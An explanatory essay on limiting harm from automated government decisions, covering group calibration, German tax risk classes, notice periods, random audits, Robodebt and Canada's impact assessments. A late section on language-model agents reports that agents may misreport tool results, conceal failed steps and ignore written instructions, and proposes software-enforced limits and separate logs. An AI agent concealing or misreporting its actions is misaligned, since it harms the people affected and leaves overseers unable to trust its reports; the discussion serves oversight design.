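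Suppose the system estimates a 4% chance that its decision is wrong for each of 10,000 people. The true error rate is 3.1% for 9,000 of them and 12% for the other 1,000, who belong to a minority. The system makes 279 errors in the first group and 120 in the second, a total of 399, which is almost exactly the predicted 4%. But it should have sent all 1,000 people in the minority to an officer, and it sent none of them.

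The system may also be too unsure about a group and send its members to an officer unnecessarily. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem under British law. It considers software that withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain, leaving the loan officer or judge to decide unaided. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are under-represented in their data, so applicants from those groups would go through manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they got.

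Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination, especially if the lender could have corrected the model's estimates. Their examples are hypothetical and involve a person deciding with the help of software, but the same objection applies to a system that decides the easy cases alone. Their preferred remedy is to show the officer the prediction with a warning, which doesn't help when no officer is involved. The operator can instead check and correct the calibration for each group, but this may require information about ethnicity or disability that it doesn't hold.

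### German tax returns

Germany's tax offices divide their work in roughly this way, although they use risk rules rather than a stated chance of error. A program checks each income tax return for risks, and an official examines those it flags. Officials also place taxpayers in one of three risk classes, because the electronic data alone aren't enough for a program to assess returns safely. *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021), a state audit report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, explains that the class determines how closely the office handles the next year's return.

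Germany's 2016 law on tax procedure was meant to compensate for a growing shortage of staff, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025). Automation has increased slowly since. The share of income tax assessments made without any official was 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025). The share is far higher in the Netherlands.

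Germany's low share may reflect caution, but it doesn't show that the right returns reach an official. Bavaria's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, wanted the state to reconsider the risk classes because of serious defects. In May 2022 the Bavarian parliament asked the government to do so and to fix the faults in the wider risk system.

### Time to object before the effect

An operator can also tell the affected person about a decision and wait before carrying it out. In version (c) of the benefits example, the 14-day delay was for officers, who had time to check only one file in five. The claimant has only her own file to check and knows more about it than they do.

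Baum and Laux argue that it matters whether somebody can still intervene before the output takes effect, not how much time passes. A notice therefore does little if the claimant can only write a letter and hope someone reads it by day 14. Her objection should automatically pause the reduction until the agency answers it.

Britain's tax authority introduced a delay of this kind when it restarted its Child Benefit checks. Parents who reply in time no longer lose money while they prove that they live in Britain, although the travel data is still unreliable.

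Notice gives little protection to people who don't reply. Robodebt gave claimants notice, then used an averaged income figure if they didn't answer. An agency could instead treat silence as uncertainty and send those files to an officer. Suppose it sends out 1,000 notices, and 500 people accept the reduction, 200 object and 300 don't answer. Officers then examine the 500 files from people who objected or didn't answer, instead of all 1,000. At 45 minutes each, that takes 375 hours rather than 750.

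In urgent cases, the operator may have to act without notice. If a passenger accuses a driver of assault, two weeks' notice would leave other passengers at risk, and a fraudster could empty an account in that time. A temporary block that ends unless someone confirms it would limit the harm to the person blocked.

### Audits, halts and mass reversals

An operator can find errors that nobody reports by having staff decide a random sample of cases from scratch. Canada's immigration department does this with some of the applications its visa system would have approved. These checks can reveal wrongful approvals, but not whether the system is too strict with some groups. To find that out, the department could compare how often officers approve applications from different groups after the system has declined to approve them. If officers approve 95% of those from Haitians and 70% of the others,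 the system is probably too strict with Haitians.

Audits are more useful if the operator decides beforehand what result will stop the system. Suppose a system makes 5,000 decisions a week and normally gets 1% wrong. Each week, staff check 200 at random, and the operator halts the system if they find eight or more errors. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance about one week in a thousand. If the rate jumped to 10%, the audit would almost certainly catch it in the first week. If it rose to only 3%, each week's audit would have about a one in four chance of catching it, so the problem could easily last a month.

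The agency also has to wait for the audit results, which is a good reason to start slowly. If officers need four weeks to obtain payslips, a system that makes 5,000 decisions a week will have made 20,000 before the first audit is complete, compared with 2,000 if it makes 500 a week. Britain's tax authority instead stepped up its Child Benefit enquiries while parents were still answering the earlier letters.

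Random audits are useful only if officials do them carefully. German law requires tax officials to check a random sample of returns, and the national working groups that evaluate the risk system rely mainly on these cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) found that officials had no specific instructions on how thoroughly to check cases, and that some of their work had serious faults. It concluded that decisions about the national system might rest on unreliable data. In Bavaria, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* also called for clearly better work on the random cases. Checking returns that look fine is dull, and officials with a backlog have an incentive to rush it.

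Once an operator has found a systematic error, it should correct every affected decision, including those nobody contested. To do so, it needs a record of which rule, model version and data produced each decision. Australia corrected all the affected Robodebt debts, but very late. A rule that suspended the scheme after, say, five tribunal rulings against averaging would have spared many people a debt.

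Reversing decisions in bulk is harder to justify when the mistakes favoured the people affected. Someone who moved to another country because of a wrongful approval may have given up her job and home. An operator that wants the benefits of making decisions in bulk should usually bear the consequences of such errors itself.

### Justifying the system before using it

Instead of relying on reviewers, Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that any human oversight it promises works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency could go ahead. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, and it can prevent faults that no reviewer could fix, such as an unlawful formula.

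Canada's compulsory impact assessment is a partial example of limiting harm without a person in every decision. For the visa system, Das and colleagues count 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The department's answers put the system at level II, moderate impact, so the department had to arrange a peer review and test for bias. The reviewers, from Canada's National Research Council, praised the method but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. People could examine that choice, which is more than most agencies offer.

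But only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer, and many of the supporting documents, including those on bias testing, aren't public. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues compare this with what applicants write on Reddit. One woman, due to give birth in November, wanted her parents with her and was afraid that another refusal would harm their future chances. An officer, not the tool, makes every refusal, and the posts don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that a delay can harm someone more than the assessment suggests.

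The spousal tool had also been through an impact assessment and a peer review. The department expected that nobody would be significantly disadvantaged as long as it moved enough staff to the manual cases, but it didn't check whether waiting times stayed equal. An approval that depends on a promise like this should lapse if the agency can't show, perhaps after six months, that it has kept the promise.

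Canada's procedure also leaves out the public approval that Green wants. The department consults outsiders, but they have no veto. Public approval would have drawbacks too, because a majority may approve a system that mainly burdens foreigners or people on benefits.

### When an agent both decides and acts

The overpayment detector produces one output, and other software acts on it. An agent built on a language model could itself read the claimant's letter, look up her wages, decide that she was overpaid, write to her, reduce her payment and pass the debt to a collector. Canada's immigration department doesn't allow generative tools such as ChatGPT to support decisions on applications, according to its 2026 briefing note.

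An agent's early mistake affects all the later steps. If each of the six steps goes right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about 11% of cases will contain at least one error. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call a real tool with the wrong settings, or misreport what a tool returned, and then build on the result. Agents may also give misleading accounts of why they acted or conceal that a step failed. An auditor who reads only the agent's report could therefore miss the error, so she needs a separate log from the payment system.

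An agent is also harder to test in advance than a fixed rule. An agency can run a fixed rule on last year's cases and see every result, but an agent can choose its own sequence of steps, so nobody can list everything it might do.

Baum and Laux suggest that people may be too slow to supervise agents as they act, but can still set limits in advance. These limits should be part of the software that controls the money, because an agent may not follow a written instruction. For example, the agency could give the agent access that lets it raise payments but not lower them. To lower a payment, the agent would have to put the reduction in a queue, where a simple program would cap the amount, send the notice and wait 14 days before the reduction took effect.

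Undoing an agent's work may also be harder. The agency can restore a payment, but it can't take back an email that told an employer about suspected fraud. The agent should therefore need approval before it contacts anyone outside the agency, even if the payment is small.

### When direct effect is easier to defend

All of these measures work better for some decisions than for others.

| | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
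|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A refund puts things right | The claimant loses her flat before the agency corrects the mistake |
| Stakes | A small parking fine | A family's whole income |
| Rules | A fixed tax rate | Whether someone made a "reasonable effort" to find work |
| Data | Figures the person declared herself | Flight bookings as evidence of where she lives |
| Chance to object | She can stop the decision before it takes effect | She doesn't know that there has been a decision |

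The first two depend on the person as well as the decision. A €300 reduction that the agency repays in two months is a reversible nuisance to someone with savings, but a tenant without any may be evicted in the meantime. An operator that knows only the amount can't tell whether the person has savings, so it should plan as if they have none.

A strength in one row doesn't necessarily make up for a weakness in another. Robodebt had a clear rule, but the rule was unlawful and was applied to data that couldn't establish whether someone owed a debt. A good opportunity to object doesn't help much if the harm is irreversible, or if the claimant would need payslips from five years ago to prove their case.

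Automatic tax assessment based on the figures a taxpayer declared does well in every row, provided she has time to object before she has to pay. Michigan's automatic fraud findings did badly in nearly all of them because the penalties were severe, fraud depends on intent, the wage data were often misleading, and many people probably never saw the questionnaire. Giving people another month to answer would have done little about the first three problems.
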